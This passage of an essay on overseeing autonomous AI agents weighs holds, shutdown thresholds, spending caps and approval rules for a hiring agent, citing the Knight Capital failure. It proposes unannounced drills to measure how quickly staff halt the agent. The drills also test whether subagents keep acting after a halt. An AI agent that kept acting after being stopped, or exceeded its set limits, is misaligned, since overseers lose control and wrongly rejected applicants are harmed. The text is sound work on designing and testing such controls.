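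The hold offers the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The first mistaken rejection, decided just after six on Friday evening, would not go out until the same time on Monday, so the staff would have nine hours to find the problem and cancel the whole batch. The harm from waiting depends on the action. An applicant who waits three more days for bad news loses a little time, but a company that held its interview invitations for three days would lose good candidates. In a hospital, the same delay could kill someone. A hold is also useless if nobody looks at the queue, which would contain about 4,000 decisions. The staff could not read them all, but a chart of rejections by qualification might be enough to reveal the problem.

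The shutdown after 500 rejections is based on the trading rule on repeated executions. It would let an error harm about as many people as a trigger at ten rejections for the same diploma would, and it would delay many more applicants unconnected to the error. But it would also work for errors that nobody thought to count.

Spending caps are simpler to set because money is easy to count. A consumer who lets her shopping agent spend €200 a week can't lose more than that in a week, but she could lose €10,400 in a year if the agent keeps buying the wrong things and she doesn't notice. A cap also has to cover the whole delegation chain, because twenty subagents with a limit of 50 messages each can send 1,000 between them. Knight made a similar mistake when it set position limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

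Requiring approval only for irreversible acts takes little of reviewers' time when such acts are rare. An AI agent that books travel might need one approval for each trip, just before it pays. In recruitment, the irreversible act is often the rejection, so the employer would still have to review nearly every file. The rule also fails if the company classifies tools, rather than actions, as reversible or irreversible, because the agent uses the same email tool to acknowledge an application and to reject it.

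For the recruitment agent, a sensible combination would be a hold on rejections, a general shutdown and a trigger for unfamiliar qualifications. None of these helps an applicant whose file contains a single odd mistake, such as parental leave misread as a dismissal, because one mistake forms no pattern and exceeds no limit. It would be found only if somebody read her file or she complained.

### The person who sets the limits and the applicant

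A personnel director who sets the shutdown at 500 rejections decides how many the agent may send before someone has to look, though not which applicants it rejects. She is exercising real human agency if she knows how the limit affects applicants, can change it, and has evidence that the shutdown works. If she merely accepts the software company's default, she is closer to Knight's chief executive, who signed a certificate about controls that could not stop the router.

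Her choice does nothing to support the applicant's agency. An applicant mistakenly rejected at 2 a.m. on Saturday needs a remedy while the job is still available. If staff halt the agent at 9 a.m. on Monday, reopen the affected files and write to the applicant by noon, she has lost 58 hours but may still get an interview. If they only halt the agent and correct the software, they protect only future applicants. A stop procedure should therefore require staff to find and notify the people already affected, and to keep the post open until someone has reconsidered them.

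The trading rules offer little guidance on this because they mainly protect firms and markets. The SEC found that Knight's trades had moved prices, so some other traders got worse terms. Its summary of the settlement lists a penalty, a censure and an independent consultant, but no payment to those traders.

Being able to stop an agent can reasonably replace human review of each action when little is at risk, the actions can be undone or compensated for, and the remedy comes in time. A calendar agent with a modest message limit could meet all three conditions. The recruitment agent could meet them for many rejections if the employer delays the emails, but not if the employer sends them immediately and relies on a stop button.

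### Drills that would settle it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but doesn't require anyone to measure how long stopping it takes. A company using a hiring agent could measure this by running unannounced drills on a copy of the agent with invented applicants, including at weekends and at twice the normal peak load. Some drills would make the agent send a flood of messages, and others would make it misjudge applicants from one small group while working at its usual speed. Observers would record how long people took to detect the fault, decide what to do and halt the agent, and how many actions its subagents took after the halt. They would also count the wrongly rejected applicants whom staff could have reconsidered before the post closed.

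If a company keeps exposure within its stated limit in each of 59 independent drills, it can be 95 per cent confident that exposure would exceed the limit less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions. It should report results for floods and quiet errors separately, because success with floods is no evidence of success with quiet errors.

If companies contained both the floods and the quiet errors and repaired the harm in time, that would be good evidence that limits set in advance and a way to stop the agents can replace routine review for actions whose harm can be compensated. If they contained the floods but missed the quiet errors, which seems more likely, they would still need holds and targeted review. If subagents kept acting after the stop, or most posts closed before staff found the people affected, regulators would have good reason to keep those decisions with people until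 companies could do better.
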